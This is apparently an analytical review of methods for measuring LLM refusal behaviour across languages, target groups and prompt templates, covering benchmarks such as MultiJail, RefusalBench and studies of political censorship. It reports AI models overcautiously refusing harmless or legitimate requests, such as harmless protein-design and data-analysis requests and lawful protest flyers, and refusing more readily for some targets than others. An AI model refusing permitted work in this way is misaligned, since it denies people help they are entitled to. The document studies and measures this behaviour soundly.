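| δ | Model and language | How much stricter this model is in this language than in English |
| b | Prompt | The prompt's difficulty in English |
| γ | Language | How much harder all prompts are in this language, for every model |
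| τ | Prompt and language | Any further difficulty of this prompt in this language |
| a | Prompt | Discrimination |

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition, so a model with θ = 1 has an 88% chance of safely answering a prompt with b = −1 and a = 1. If δ is −0.3, γ is 0.2 and τ is 0.5 in Swahili, the chance falls to 73%. The log-odds of a safe answer fall by one unit, of which 0.3 comes from the model (δ), 0.2 from the language as a whole (γ) and 0.5 from this prompt's differential item functioning (DIF) between languages (τ).

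The answers alone can't determine how much to assign to τ and how much to γ. Raising every prompt's τ in Swahili by 0.2 and lowering γ by 0.2 would leave all the predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore used anchor prompts. They discarded prompts with nearly all safe or nearly all unsafe answers, then kept the 40 whose behavior in the other languages differed least, on average, from their behavior in English. Purification had left no anchors, because a prompt could behave similarly in eight languages but differently in the ninth.

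The 40 anchors are soft, meaning that the fit strongly favors τ values near zero but lets them differ slightly. The other 275 prompts have a sparse prior, which assumes that most gaps are near zero and a few may be large. The absolute correlation between γ and the average τ was 0.08 with this prior and 0.19 with a bell-curve prior, so the two terms overlapped less with the sparse prior.

Zhang and colleagues simulated data in which they knew which prompts had gaps, to check the anchors. The table shows how many of the 40 chosen anchors were contaminated, meaning they had a gap.

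| Prompts with a gap | Contaminated anchors, gaps in both directions | Contaminated anchors, all gaps in one direction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 0.9% | 8.1% |
| 40% | 2.4% | 33.8% |
| 50% | 4.2% | 60.4% |

When half the prompts shifted in the same direction, the method did worse than picking anchors at random. This is an example of the identification limit, since a shift that many prompts share starts to look like the language's baseline. In the real data, 59% of the estimated gaps were positive, which is probably closer to the balanced case. But those estimates come from the same anchors, and Zhang and colleagues treat a simulation based on them only as a consistency check. In a separate test, even the anchors showed non-uniform DIF in an average of three of the nine other languages, compared with 5.6 for the remaining prompts.

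The answers also can't separate δ from γ, because adding the same amount to a language's γ and to every model's δ in that language changes no prediction. Anchors don't help because they restrict only τ. We therefore can't tell from the answers whether Swahili prompts are harder to refuse or all the models are laxer in Swahili. This ambiguity doesn't affect differences between models within a language, so the evidence that one model loses more strictness in Swahili than another is firmer than any claim about how much either loses.

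### Models that were least safe in English

Of the 61 configurations, 22 gave a larger share of unsafe answers in English than in any other language tested, although earlier studies had found that models are usually less safe in languages with little training data. The 22 were all 16 versions of Grok, all four of DeepSeek and two of the five versions of Claude. Across the Grok versions, 22.0% of English answers were unsafe, compared with 12.3% of Bengali ones. GPT models more often did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

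This finding is based on counts of unsafe answers, so it doesn't depend on the anchors. The count of 22 overstates the independent evidence, because many configurations are the same model at different randomness settings. With one setting per model, the pattern appeared in six of 16 models.

Grok's rate may be lower outside English because it didn't understand the requests. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to look for answers that showed a failure to understand, in English and the three languages with the least training data. The model classified 2.2% of Grok's answers this way, and leaving them out changed the unsafe rates by less than one percentage point.

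The prompts could also work better in English, the language they were written in. Zhang and colleagues reply that such a weakness would affect every family of models, whereas GPT and Grok moved in opposite directions. This is a good argument against an artifact shared by all models, but it doesn't exclude one that affects only some, which the judge could introduce. Three language models that judged a sample of the answers disagreed more often on Javanese (16.0%) than on English (9.5%), and their errors may depend on how each tested model phrases its refusals.

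On XSafety, a second set of multilingual prompts, 22 of 53 configurations were again least safe in English. The replication was only partial, because eight fewer Grok configurations and eight more GPT configurations showed the pattern than with the first set. The effect of English therefore seems to depend on the prompts as well as the model.

*PowerBench* (2026), which measures bias in requests that would shift power between groups, also found that different models refuse more often in different languages. The effect of language can depend on the subject too. Pan and Xu (2026), discussed in *PowerBench*, found that models from China refuse questions about Chinese politics more often in Chinese than in English. The requests in *PowerBench* don't concern Chinese politics, and its 22 models refused them in Chinese about as often as in the average language. A single correction for Chinese would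 therefore be wrong for at least one of these subjects.

Models' rankings can be more stable than their scores. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models scenarios with two legitimate choices that reflect different cultural values, and gave 11 of the models a Russian translation as well. The ranking stayed stable across languages, topics, assigned roles and randomness settings, even where scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. Such scores can show that one model leans further toward a value than another, but they aren't fixed positions. Refusals seem to call for more caution, because in the MultiJail results Grok and GPT changed in opposite directions between English and other languages.

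Ranking the MultiJail configurations by their pooled rate of unsafe answers in all ten languages, instead of by estimated strictness (θ), moved 43% of them by at least ten places. Much of this movement is probably because θ describes strictness in English. Within a single language, rankings by unsafe answers agreed closely with rankings by θ + δ.

### What the largest gaps between translations contain

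If poor translation caused most of the prompt-by-language gaps, τ should be larger where the translation is worse. But automatic measures of translation quality correlated with τ only weakly, at about −0.10, and so explained about 1% of the variation. These measures are unreliable, as they agreed only loosely with native speakers. However, native speakers' own ratings, available for Chinese, Thai and Bengali, correlated with τ even less, at −0.01.

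Bad translations can still ruin individual prompts. Native speakers rated 40 of the 945 translations as poor or unintelligible. These had an average τ of 0.58, compared with 0.13 for good translations, but there were too few to explain much of the overall variation. Zhang and colleagues found six severe mistranslations among the prompts with the most extreme gaps, compared with the two expected by chance.

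All six mistranslated prompts are in Bengali or Chinese, and they come from four English prompts. In Bengali, hot-wiring a car became warming it up, and selling drugs to children became selling medicine to children. In Chinese, drugging someone's drink became secretly drinking it. Each change made the request milder. The judge scored 57% of the Bengali answers about the car as unsafe, although some may have only answered the harmless question of how to warm it up.

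One prompt can also distort conclusions about a whole subject. Among the 100 largest gaps, the 18 for theft had the highest average of any category, at 4.0. But at least eight of those 18 came from the prompt about hot-wiring a car, with gaps between 2.4 and 8.6. Without those eight, the average for theft falls to about 2.1, near the bottom of the category ranking. The finding that models' safety transfers especially poorly for theft therefore depends largely on this one prompt.

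Mistranslation may not fully explain that prompt's gap either. The gap in Thai was 7.9, almost as large as in Bengali, yet the Thai version isn't among the six severe mistranslations. Since τ compares each language with English, a prompt that models refuse unusually often in English would show a positive gap in every other language. The English word "hot-wire" might trigger refusals that its translations don't.

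More generally, the choice of reference language affects which prompts have the largest gaps. Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of the other nine languages as the reference. Any two of the resulting lists of the 100 largest gaps shared about 55 prompts on average. That is far more than chance would produce, but changing the reference language still typically replaces nearly half the list.

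Refusal scores can differ between languages even when the translation is faultless. Native speakers examined 30 well-translated prompts with extreme gaps and found a cultural mismatch in 12, such as a reference to the FBI or a US Social Security number. A model that answers such a request more readily in Bengali might apply a looser standard in that language, or the request might seem less dangerous in that setting.

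The gaps are reproducible. Estimates of τ from two halves of the data correlated at 0.90, and including τ improved predictions of held-out answers from 0.887 to 0.939, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This rules out random noise as the main source of the gaps, but a mistranslated prompt could produce a reproducible gap even if there were no real difference in what a model is disposed to refuse.

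### How much translation alters questions with right answers

Tests of ability are a useful comparison because an arithmetic problem has the same correct answer in every language. If a problem becomes unusually hard when translated, nobody would take that as a difference in values.

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tested 102 models on 250 arithmetic problems in 11 languages (MGSM) and 103 models on 400 exam questions in seven languages (Global MMLU). The paper used the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages as anchors. It then tested whether each remaining question was harder or easier than its English version after adjusting for the language's overall difficulty.

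On average, 48.3% of the tested questions on MGSM and 31.8% on MMLU showed significant DIF. The MMLU rate ranged from 21% in Spanish to 69% in Swahili, while the highest MGSM rate was 63%, in Swahili and Telugu. On questions with significant DIF, a model with a 50% chance of answering correctly in one language would typically have a chance about 38 percentage points higher or lower in the other.

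These percentages exclude the anchors, which were chosen for being the most stable questions. If none of the 63 MGSM anchors had DIF, the share for the whole benchmark would be about 36%. The adjustment also removes any change that affects all questions equally, so the percentages don't measure the full effect of translation.

Discrimination was even less stable than difficulty. Its correlation between languages averaged about 0.10 on both benchmarks. On MGSM, estimates from two halves of the models correlated at about 0.61 within the same language, so estimation error alone doesn't explain the instability. A question that separates strong models from weak ones in English may therefore do so poorly in Japanese. For yes/no items, a change in discrimination violates strict invariance even where difficulty stays the same. Dhar and colleagues could not find anchors with stable discrimination.

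One result suggests that the flag rate is not a good measure of translation quality. Questions in science and medicine kept their order of difficulty across languages better than questions in other subjects, yet science, technology and mathematics had the highest flag rate on MMLU, at 45%. Both can be true because many items can shift in difficulty by a significant amount while the set keeps roughly the same order.

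The models in this study all had fewer than 20 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). Awkward translations may affect larger models less, so the rates may be lower for the models that people use most. The rates also can't be compared directly with the MultiJail results, because Zhang and colleagues estimated the size of each gap instead of reporting the share of significant gaps. But they show that translation can alter a third or more of the tested items even when values are not involved. A prompt that shows DIF between English and Swahili is therefore weak evidence of a value difference until someone has checked the meaning of the Swahili version.

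## If a model refuses more often for one target than another, is the gap consistent?

Swapping the target of a request often changes more than the target, just as translating a request often changes more than its language. If a model insults one nationality on request and refuses to insult another, it may protect some groups more than others, or the gap may be specific to one prompt template. To claim that two models differ in values here is to claim that one model's gap between the targets is larger than the other's, and that this holds across most templates.

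### Harmful requests about different groups

In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) adapted 800 templates that ask for harmful content about a group, such as a blog post arguing that its members don't deserve an education. They filled each template with 41 groups: 21 nationalities, ten religions, five genders and five sexual orientations. They sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, running Gemini once with its safety filter off and once with the filter blocking only high-risk content.

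Mexicans were among the three most refused nationalities in every model, while Americans, Canadians and the French were among the least refused. Among religions, all the models refused most often for Jews and Muslims and least often for Taoists. The models differed more on gender. Llama and Gemini complied least often when the target was transgender men or women, but GPT-4o showed no significant difference (Khorramrouz and Levy report two p-values for it, 0.087 and 0.209).

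All three models share much of this pattern, so it reflects differences between the targets more than differences between the models. *Safety Is Not Universal* (2026) also found a largely shared ranking, with above-average protection for Black people and below-average protection for people with physical disabilities.

Khorramrouz and Levy used a chi-square test, which compares the groups' totals of refusals, partial refusals and compliant answers. A significant result doesn't show how many templates contribute to the gap. It could also come from the split between partial refusals and compliant answers, which the labels don't capture reliably. A keyword filter sorted some answers, and each model labeled the rest of its own. The labels' F1 score (1 is perfect) was 0.98 for refusals but only about 0.55 for each of the other two classes. They also ran the experiment only once, in English.

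Turning on Gemini's filter hardly changed its overall mix of answers, but the chi-square statistic for differences between groups at least roughly doubled on all four attributes. For nationality, it rose from 839 to 1,615. With the same number of prompts, a rise this large means larger differences between groups, so the filter probably reacts to some groups more than others, which an overall refusal rate would not show.

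Some of the protection also depended on the form of the request. Khorramrouz and Levy took harmful text that Llama had written about one group and asked it to adapt the text to a group it had refused to attack. Of 500 such rewrites, one annotator judged 94% successful and the other 85%, although some were milder than the originals. A gap that disappears so easily when the form of the request changes is weak evidence of a value difference as defined here.

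A model that rarely refuses can't have a large gap between targets. *VISTA* (2026), which tested models that also process images, found that Qwen2-VL refused 51% of prompts about Asian people and 35% of those about Black people. Four of the other models refused at most 2.2% of prompts about any group. Their small gaps don't show that they would treat the groups alike on the kinds of requests they refuse more often.

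### Political requests about China

Chinese regulations require developers to restrict politically sensitive content, so models from China are an obvious place to look for target gaps. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked four models from China and five from the United States 145 questions about Chinese politics, generally in 100 separate conversations per model. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%, while the American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

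To test whether the Chinese models were simply more reluctant to answer anything, Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 of their 145 questions, on less sensitive topics that a censored Chinese search engine still covers. The Chinese models refused these much less often, and the gap between Chinese and American models shrank. Pan and Xu compared the 30 questions with the full set, which includes them, so the contrast with the other 115 must be larger than the one they plotted. Switching to English also lowered refusals, but by less than the difference between Chinese and American models.

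Pan and Xu caution that their observational study cannot show that regulation caused the refusals. They also kept each question's wording fixed, and note that calling Ai Weiwei an "artist" instead of a "pro-democracy activist" might change the answers. Their sensitive and less sensitive questions don't come from shared templates, so they differ in wording as well as subject. The keyword rule for refusals includes "I do not know", so it can count a short admission of ignorance as a refusal.

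*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) uses 216 political prompts on 18 topics. Each prompt supports or opposes a government policy and asks for help either with organizing a peaceful, lawful action, such as a petition, or with writing something alone. The versions of a prompt differ only in the government they name and in whether they use cities in China, cities in a foreign democracy or invented towns.

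| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four developed in China | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four developed in the US | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

All four Chinese models refused more often for China than for a foreign democracy, by 38 to 79 percentage points. They refused about as often for invented towns as for foreign democracies, so naming a place is not enough to trigger a refusal. But the American models also refused more often for China, by 23 points, so only 39 points of the Chinese models' 62-point gap separate the two groups.

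The American models' gap is almost entirely in organizing requests, while the Chinese models' gap covers both organizing and writing requests. The published percentages imply that the American models refused 67 prompts in all, 65 of which asked for help with organizing, so they refused about 45% of the organizing requests about China and 1% of the writing requests. The Chinese models refused 248 of 288 prompts about China. Even if they refused all 144 organizing requests, they must also have refused at least 104 of the 144 writing requests, or 72%.

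The Chinese models' gap kept the same direction across languages, but in Chinese it fell from 62 points to 18. Part of the drop comes from how refusal is defined, because the models more often gave heavily qualified partial help in Chinese. If those answers count as refusals, the gap is 32 points.

A broader comparison in the same study was much less stable. Liu and colleagues compared political requests with other harmful requests of similar severity, and found that the refusal gap between Chinese and American models was 18 points larger on the political ones. When they reassigned the labels "Chinese" and "American" in every possible way, 24% of the assignments produced an effect at least that large. Leaving out GPT-4o and Gemini 3.5 Flash removed the effect.

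### Gaps that depend on the template

The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about online content, published *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* in 2026. Researchers sent seven prompt templates to ten models, five times for each target. The targets were leaders and institutions in ten jurisdictions. Five of the jurisdictions actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities, and the other five have no such laws or rarely enforce them.

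| Request | Few or no enforced laws | Enforced laws |
|---|---|---|
| Protest flyer or satirical limerick | 14% refused | 34% refused |
| Yes-or-no political opinion | 41% | 41% |
| Text satirizing or justifying violence | 94% | 92% |

The 20-point gap appears only for flyers and limericks. On violent content, most models refused nearly everything, which left little room for a gap. The averages for opinions are equal because differences in opposite directions cancel out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 59% of flyers and limericks about restrictive jurisdictions and 16% of those about permissive ones, but on opinions it refused more often for the permissive ones. Grok 4 Fast never refused a flyer or limerick, but on violent content it refused 89% of requests about restrictive jurisdictions and 61% of those about permissive ones.

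Anyone who tested only one kind of template could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about either model. The Oversight Board's regression estimates that enforced laws multiply the odds of refusing a flyer or limerick by 8.6, with a 95% interval from 2.8 to 27. The regression allows each model its own overall refusal rate but assumes the same target gap for all of them, so it supports a claim about the ten models on average and doesn't test whether Claude's gap is larger than Llama's.

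### Bias scores that leave out refusals

Many studies of bias score the text of each answer for insults or stereotypes but never count refusals. They often remove refusals before scoring because there is nothing to score. *Refusal Is Not Scored* examined what this removes. It gave three small models prompts about people with mental health conditions, described as either American or North Korean. Some prompts asked how the model would feel about a situation, and others asked what to do.

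Only Llama 3.1 8B refused, and it refused requests about North Koreans more often than requests about Americans on both kinds of prompt. On the first kind, it refused 43 of 60 requests about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. On the second, it refused 58 of 60 about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans. Removing the refusals from the data also removes this difference.

Putting the refusals back doesn't solve the problem. Seven scoring tools, including word lists and language-model judges, scored all 154 refusals, and none identified the gap. The tools score one answer at a time, and a polite refusal usually looks unbiased. On the first set of prompts, the Llama judge flagged answers about North Koreans 2.38 times as often as answers about Americans. Including the refusals lowered the ratio to 2.03, so North Koreans seemed to face less bias even though the model refused more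 often for them.

One word list showed a larger gap, but only because it contains "can" and the software split "can't" in two. The original search for refusals didn't recognize the curly apostrophe used in twenty refusals about North Koreans. Missing those refusals would have reduced the ratio of refusal rates on the second set from 1.76 to 1.15.

The paper recommends reporting each group's refusal rate alongside scores for the remaining answers. This also matters when comparing models. *Cross-National Audit*, which compares how favorably models describe countries in different languages, excludes prompts that a model refused. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of prompts and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%, so the two models' scores are based on different sets of prompts.

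### Separating models, targets and templates

To measure both a target gap and its consistency, researchers can send every template with every target to every model, several times each. A logistic mixed model then divides the log-odds of refusal into parts:

log-odds(refuse) = μ + M + T + P + TP + MP + MT + MTP.

M stands for the model, T for the target, P for the template and μ for the overall level. Letters written together stand for an effect specific to that combination.

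| Term | What it absorbs |
|---|---|
| Model (M) | A model's overall strictness |
| Target (T) | Anything that makes all models refuse more for one target |
| Template (P) | Anything that makes all models refuse one template more, such as a more harmful task |
| Target-by-template (TP) | A combination that all models find worse, such as a protest flyer for a country that bans protests |
| Model-by-template (MP) | One model's reaction to a template's wording, whatever the target |
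| Model-by-target (MT) | How much larger one model's target gap is than another's, on average over templates |
| Model-by-target-by-template (MTP) | How much that difference changes from one template to the next |

The model-by-target term is the evidence for a difference in values, and the three-way term shows how consistent that difference is across templates. The method is called "mixed" because it treats some effects as fixed and others as random draws from a larger population. Researchers usually treat the models and targets as fixed because they want to know about those particular ones, and the templates as random because the templates stand for many other possible requests.

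Published analyses tend to include only some of these terms. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) uses a logistic mixed model of refusals in which the effect of race can vary by topic and each prompt has its own baseline, but there is no term for the AI model. Weidener and colleagues instead use standard errors that account for similarity between answers to the same prompt. This makes the test of an average difference more reliable, but it doesn't estimate how the difference varies between prompts.

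A gap in refusals may vary between behaviors even when the interaction test is not significant. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026) crossed five kinds of relationship with four kinds of behavior and found that refusals by Claude and ChatGPT depended strongly on the relationship. This effect did not vary significantly between behaviors (p = 0.59 for Claude and 0.51 for ChatGPT). But the estimates for Claude were so imprecise that the test could easily miss a large difference between behaviors. The largest relationship effect had an odds ratio with a 95% interval from 5 to 275.

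As with the synonym swaps, percentage points and odds can rank the gaps differently. In Liu and colleagues' data, Doubao refuses requests about China 38 points more often than requests about foreign democracies, and Kimi 74 points more often. But both models' odds of refusing are about 45 times higher for China. Doubao's gap is smaller in points because it already refuses 61% of the requests about foreign democracies.

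Which group of models has the larger gap depends on the scale, so anyone comparing them has to say which scale they used. The Chinese models have the larger gap in percentage points, at 62 compared with 23 for the American models. Their odds of refusal rise about 20-fold. The American models refused nothing about foreign democracies, so the increase in their odds has no finite value, but a single refusal among the 288 prompts would have made it about 85-fold.

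### The same average from 40 templates or from six

Take 40 templates, two targets and two models, A and B. For each template, calculate

D = (A₁ − A₂) − (B₁ − B₂),

where A₁ is A's refusal rate for target 1, A₂ is its rate for target 2, and B₁ and B₂ are the same for B. D shows how much larger A's target gap is than B's on that template. Suppose it averages 15 points.

An average gap of 15 points across 40 templates could come from a 15-point gap in every template, or from a 100-point gap in six templates and no gap in the other 34.

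In the second case, the standard error of the average is √(0.15 × 0.85/40) ≈ 0.056, or 5.6 points. Dividing the 15-point average by this gives a z of about 2.7, well above the usual threshold of 1.96. The result is significant even though the two models have the same target gap in 85% of the templates. This is a valid result, because the test is only for whether the average differs from zero.

| Measure | 15 points in every template | 100 points in six templates |
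|---|---|---|
| Average D | 15 points | 15 points |
| Median D | 15 points | 0 points |
| Templates where D is above zero | 40 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Average after removing the six largest | 15 points | 0 points |

With few answers per prompt, noise blurs the difference that a plot of D for all 40 templates would otherwise make obvious. Suppose A's true refusal rates are 55% and 40% in every template and B's are 40% for both targets. With ten answers per prompt, chance alone gives D a standard deviation of about 31 points, close to the 36 points in the six-template case. D would be above zero in fewer than two thirds of the templates, although the true difference is the same in all of them.

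A mixed model can use repeated answers to the same prompt to estimate random variation in the answers and separate it from real variation between templates. With one answer per prompt, it cannot distinguish the two without further assumptions. Detecting an interaction, meaning a gap between targets that changes with the template, also takes more data than detecting a simple difference in refusal rates.

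Once the noise is accounted for, the spread of the three-way term can be used to estimate how often a difference between models will keep its sign in new templates. Suppose A's target gap exceeds B's by one unit of log-odds on average. If this difference follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 across templates, A's gap will be larger in about 98% of new templates. With a standard deviation of 2, it will be larger in only 69%. A bell curve is a poor description of an effect that is large in six templates and absent elsewhere, so the plot is still necessary.

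The standard sign test ignores ties, so in the six-template case it would count six differences in A's direction and none in B's. That gives a p-value of about 0.03, which looks like agreement across templates. Reporting the 34 ties with the p-value prevents this mistake.

Replication on new templates is a better test, but the choice of templates matters. Splitting the 40 at random would put about three of the six unusual ones in each half, so both halves would show an average gap near 15 points. Holding out a whole kind of template is stricter, because if all six ask for jokes, the gap disappears from a set without jokes. Small sets can also miss the effect by chance. If 15% of possible templates show it, about 20% of new ten-template sets will contain none of them (0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20).

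A gap that appears in only six templates can still reflect a value difference, though a narrower one than the average suggests. If the six all ask for help with protests but use different wording, we can say that A is stricter about protests involving target 1. The American models' reluctance to help organize action in China is an example. If the six have only a phrase in common, that phrase is probably causing the gap.

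### When a new target changes the request

Prompts built from the same template can make different requests when the target changes. Organizing a street protest carries different risks in Lyon and Guangzhou, even if the prompt calls both protests lawful. *Refusal Is Not Scored* raises a similar problem with North Korea, where a model may refuse because of sanctions rather than nationality. In biology, the proteins in a matched set are chosen to differ in how dangerous they are.

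The harm of a request can also change with the target. One of Khorramrouz and Levy's templates is a request for a news report blaming a group for global conflicts. Propagandists have made that accusation against Jews for generations, but rarely against Taoists. A model that values both groups equally could reasonably refuse more often when the target is Jews. Khorramrouz and Levy acknowledge that they didn't measure how the severity of the harm changes with the group.

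If every model reacts to these differences in the same way, the target and target-by-template terms absorb them. These differences affect the model-by-target term only when models react to them differently. For example, model A may give more weight to users' safety than model B does, and so refuse more often to help with protests in China. That would be a difference in values, but about risk to users rather than sympathy for the Chinese government.

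Some evidence supports the safety explanation. When models in the Oversight Board's study advised against protesting in restrictive jurisdictions, 57% of their rationales mentioned "risk", compared with 12% for permissive ones. However, the Board warns that models' explanations do not reliably show why they answered as they did.

Control targets can rule out some explanations for a gap. Liu and colleagues' invented towns show that naming a place doesn't produce the gap. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues tested personas that allow a similar check. A Black persona raised the log-odds of refusal by 2.62 over the baseline and a White persona raised them by 2.18, so most of the effect seems to come from mentioning race at all.

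Other controls change the content. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 models would write social media posts spreading claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed sources. A model might refuse because it recognizes a harmful claim or because it avoids politics, so the benchmark also included harmless political claims and well-founded claims critical of China. Except for GLM 5.2, the Chinese models' compliance was 55 to 78 points lower on the claims critical of China than on matched harmless ones. Neither general caution about politics nor the detection of false claims explains a gap that large.

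All of Liu and colleagues' real foreign targets are democracies, so China differs from them both in its connection to the Chinese developers and in the danger protesters face. A control country with laws similar to China's but no connection to the developers would help separate these explanations.

Legal danger alone doesn't explain the refusals in the Oversight Board's data. Llama 4 Maverick refused all five requests for a flyer criticizing the leader of China, and all five for each of the kings of Thailand and Cambodia. It refused only one of five about the Saudi crown prince and none about the president of Turkey, although all five jurisdictions enforce laws against such criticism. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests for flyers and limericks about Taiwan, where the criticism is legal, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive jurisdictions. An invented country with China's laws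 would be a cleaner control, because it would keep the legal danger but remove the name.

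## Does a higher refusal rate show stricter values?

A gap in refusal rates between targets can also be a sign of good judgement. If one version of a request concerns a harmless protein and the other a toxin, most people would want a model to refuse the second more often. An overall refusal rate doesn't show whether the model does this, because it combines justified and unjustified refusals.

### Threshold and discrimination

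Suppose three models each receive 100 dangerous requests and 100 harmless ones. The hit rate is the share of dangerous requests a model refuses, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless ones it refuses. Youden's J is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. It is 1 for a model that refuses every dangerous request and no harmless one, and 0 for a model that refuses both kinds equally often.

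| Model | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Refusal rate | J | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 10 | 40% | 0.60 | 1.8 |
| B | 45 | 35 | 40% | 0.10 | 0.3 |
| C | 94 | 39 | 66.5% | 0.55 | 1.8 |

Models A and B have the same refusal rate, but B refuses harmless requests nearly as often as dangerous ones. Model C refuses far more often than A and distinguishes harmless requests from dangerous ones about as well.

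The last column comes from signal detection theory, which assigns each request a level of apparent danger. A model refuses when that level exceeds its threshold. Apparent danger follows one bell curve for harmless requests and another, centered higher up, for dangerous ones. The distance between the centers, in standard deviations, is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Model C is model A with a threshold one standard deviation lower. Its J is slightly different, so J depends partly on the threshold too.

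A lower refusal threshold is the closest match to stricter values, because it means declining at a smaller apparent risk. Being better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones is a skill, and the strictness factor that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found is closer to a threshold than to this skill.

Changing the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request) mostly moves the threshold for refusing. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested 13 models with eight kinds of system prompt. All 13 had a lower threshold when the prompt stressed refusing than when it stressed answering. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, the average shift would raise hits from about 74% to 82% and false alarms from 4% to 7%. Effects on d′ were smaller and varied in direction between models. The three commercial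 models received only 28 to 30 requests each, so the evidence comes mainly from the ten open-weight models.

Training can also move only the threshold. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when models decide to act, training shifted the threshold in four models without a significant change in discrimination.

### How RefusalBench grades its prompts

Weidener and colleagues use RefusalBench's 47 matched sets of three protein-design prompts to measure hits and false alarms on similar requests. Fixed rules based on public databases and official lists of dangerous organisms classify each prompt's target as harmless, borderline or dual-use, meaning the research could also serve a harmful purpose. The prompts cover eight kinds of task, from predicting a protein's structure to designing enzymes.

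Another 15 prompts serve as controls. They openly seek a harmful result and mention no medical or defensive purpose, so a well-calibrated model should refuse them at least 95% of the time. Eight of the 19 models met that threshold. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused once in 75 answers.

Every model answered each prompt five times with the same short, neutral system prompt. Three judges from companies with no model under test labeled each answer, and the majority label counted. An NVIDIA model added late had only two judges. The refusal rates below combine direct and indirect refusals.

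| Model | Harmless | Borderline | Dual-use | All prompts | J, dual-use | J, controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.038 | 0.085 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 90.9% | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 75.0% | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 74.6% | 0.677 | 0.677 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 0.298 | 0.421 |
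| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.787 | 0.970 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 0.132 | 0.922 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.004 | 0.013 |

Kimi K2.6 refused most and hardly distinguished between the risk classes. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh of 19 by refusal rate and first by J.

Grok's first place depends on the measure. J gives equal weight to a missed danger and a blocked harmless request, and Grok missed 18% of the dual-use requests while Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed none. With the usual correction for rates of 100%, Sonnet's d′ is about 3.3 and Grok's is about 2.8. Sonnet's figure is very sensitive to that correction, so it is unclear which model ranks higher.

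### Who decides what counts as a hit?

The dual-use prompts describe legitimate research, so counting every refusal of them as correct is a value judgement. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* points out that a threshold measured on a benchmark with yes/no labels depends on those labels. Gemini 3.1 Pro seems to discriminate poorly, ranking eighth, if it ought to refuse the dual-use requests, but it ranks second if it ought to refuse only the controls. Applied Scientific Intelligence, the company behind RefusalBench, ranks models by the controls on its public leaderboard, while the paper mainly uses the dual-use prompts. The controls are the easier test because they differ from the harmless prompts in stated purpose as well as target.

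Even the matched prompts may be easier to tell apart than they look. In the sample set that Weidener and colleagues print, the dual-use version explicitly labels its target a restricted toxin. A system could use that label to separate it from the harmless version without understanding the biology.

The models also differ in which tasks they treat as risky. GPT-5.5 refused a smaller share of requests overall than Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but it refused 97% of the requests for data-analysis scripts, while those three refused 47% to 48% of them. This reversal couldn't happen if the models all ranked requests by danger in the same way and differed only in how much danger they accepted. Tests for differential item functioning are designed to detect this kind of reversal.

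### Claude Opus 4.7 and the ceiling

J fell from 0.667 to 0.234 between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The newer model refused 23 prompts that the older one had mostly answered, and 21 of those were harmless. No prompt changed in the other direction. Weidener and colleagues call this a loss of calibration.

The drop in J makes the newer system worse for a researcher with harmless work to do, but a lower threshold for refusing would be enough to produce it. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use request, so refusing more readily could add almost nothing except refusals of harmless requests. The results can't show whether the newer system had also become worse at telling the classes of request apart.

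When hit rates stay below 100%, researchers can separate changes in d′ from changes in the threshold. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, refrain from acting when they should. Between two generations of DeepSeek models, d′ barely changed (1.27 to 1.32), while the threshold shifted toward acting. The threshold also shifted toward acting from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, but d′ rose from 1.37 to 1.78.

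### Answers that hedge but help

The gap between Grok 4.20's and Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rates on dual-use requests depends mostly on how partial answers are scored. Under yes/no scoring, Grok refused 82% of requests and Gemini refused 17%. But Gemini gave partial help with caveats in another 64% of its answers, and Grok did so in 2%. Counting those answers as refusals shrinks the gap from 65 points to less than 3.

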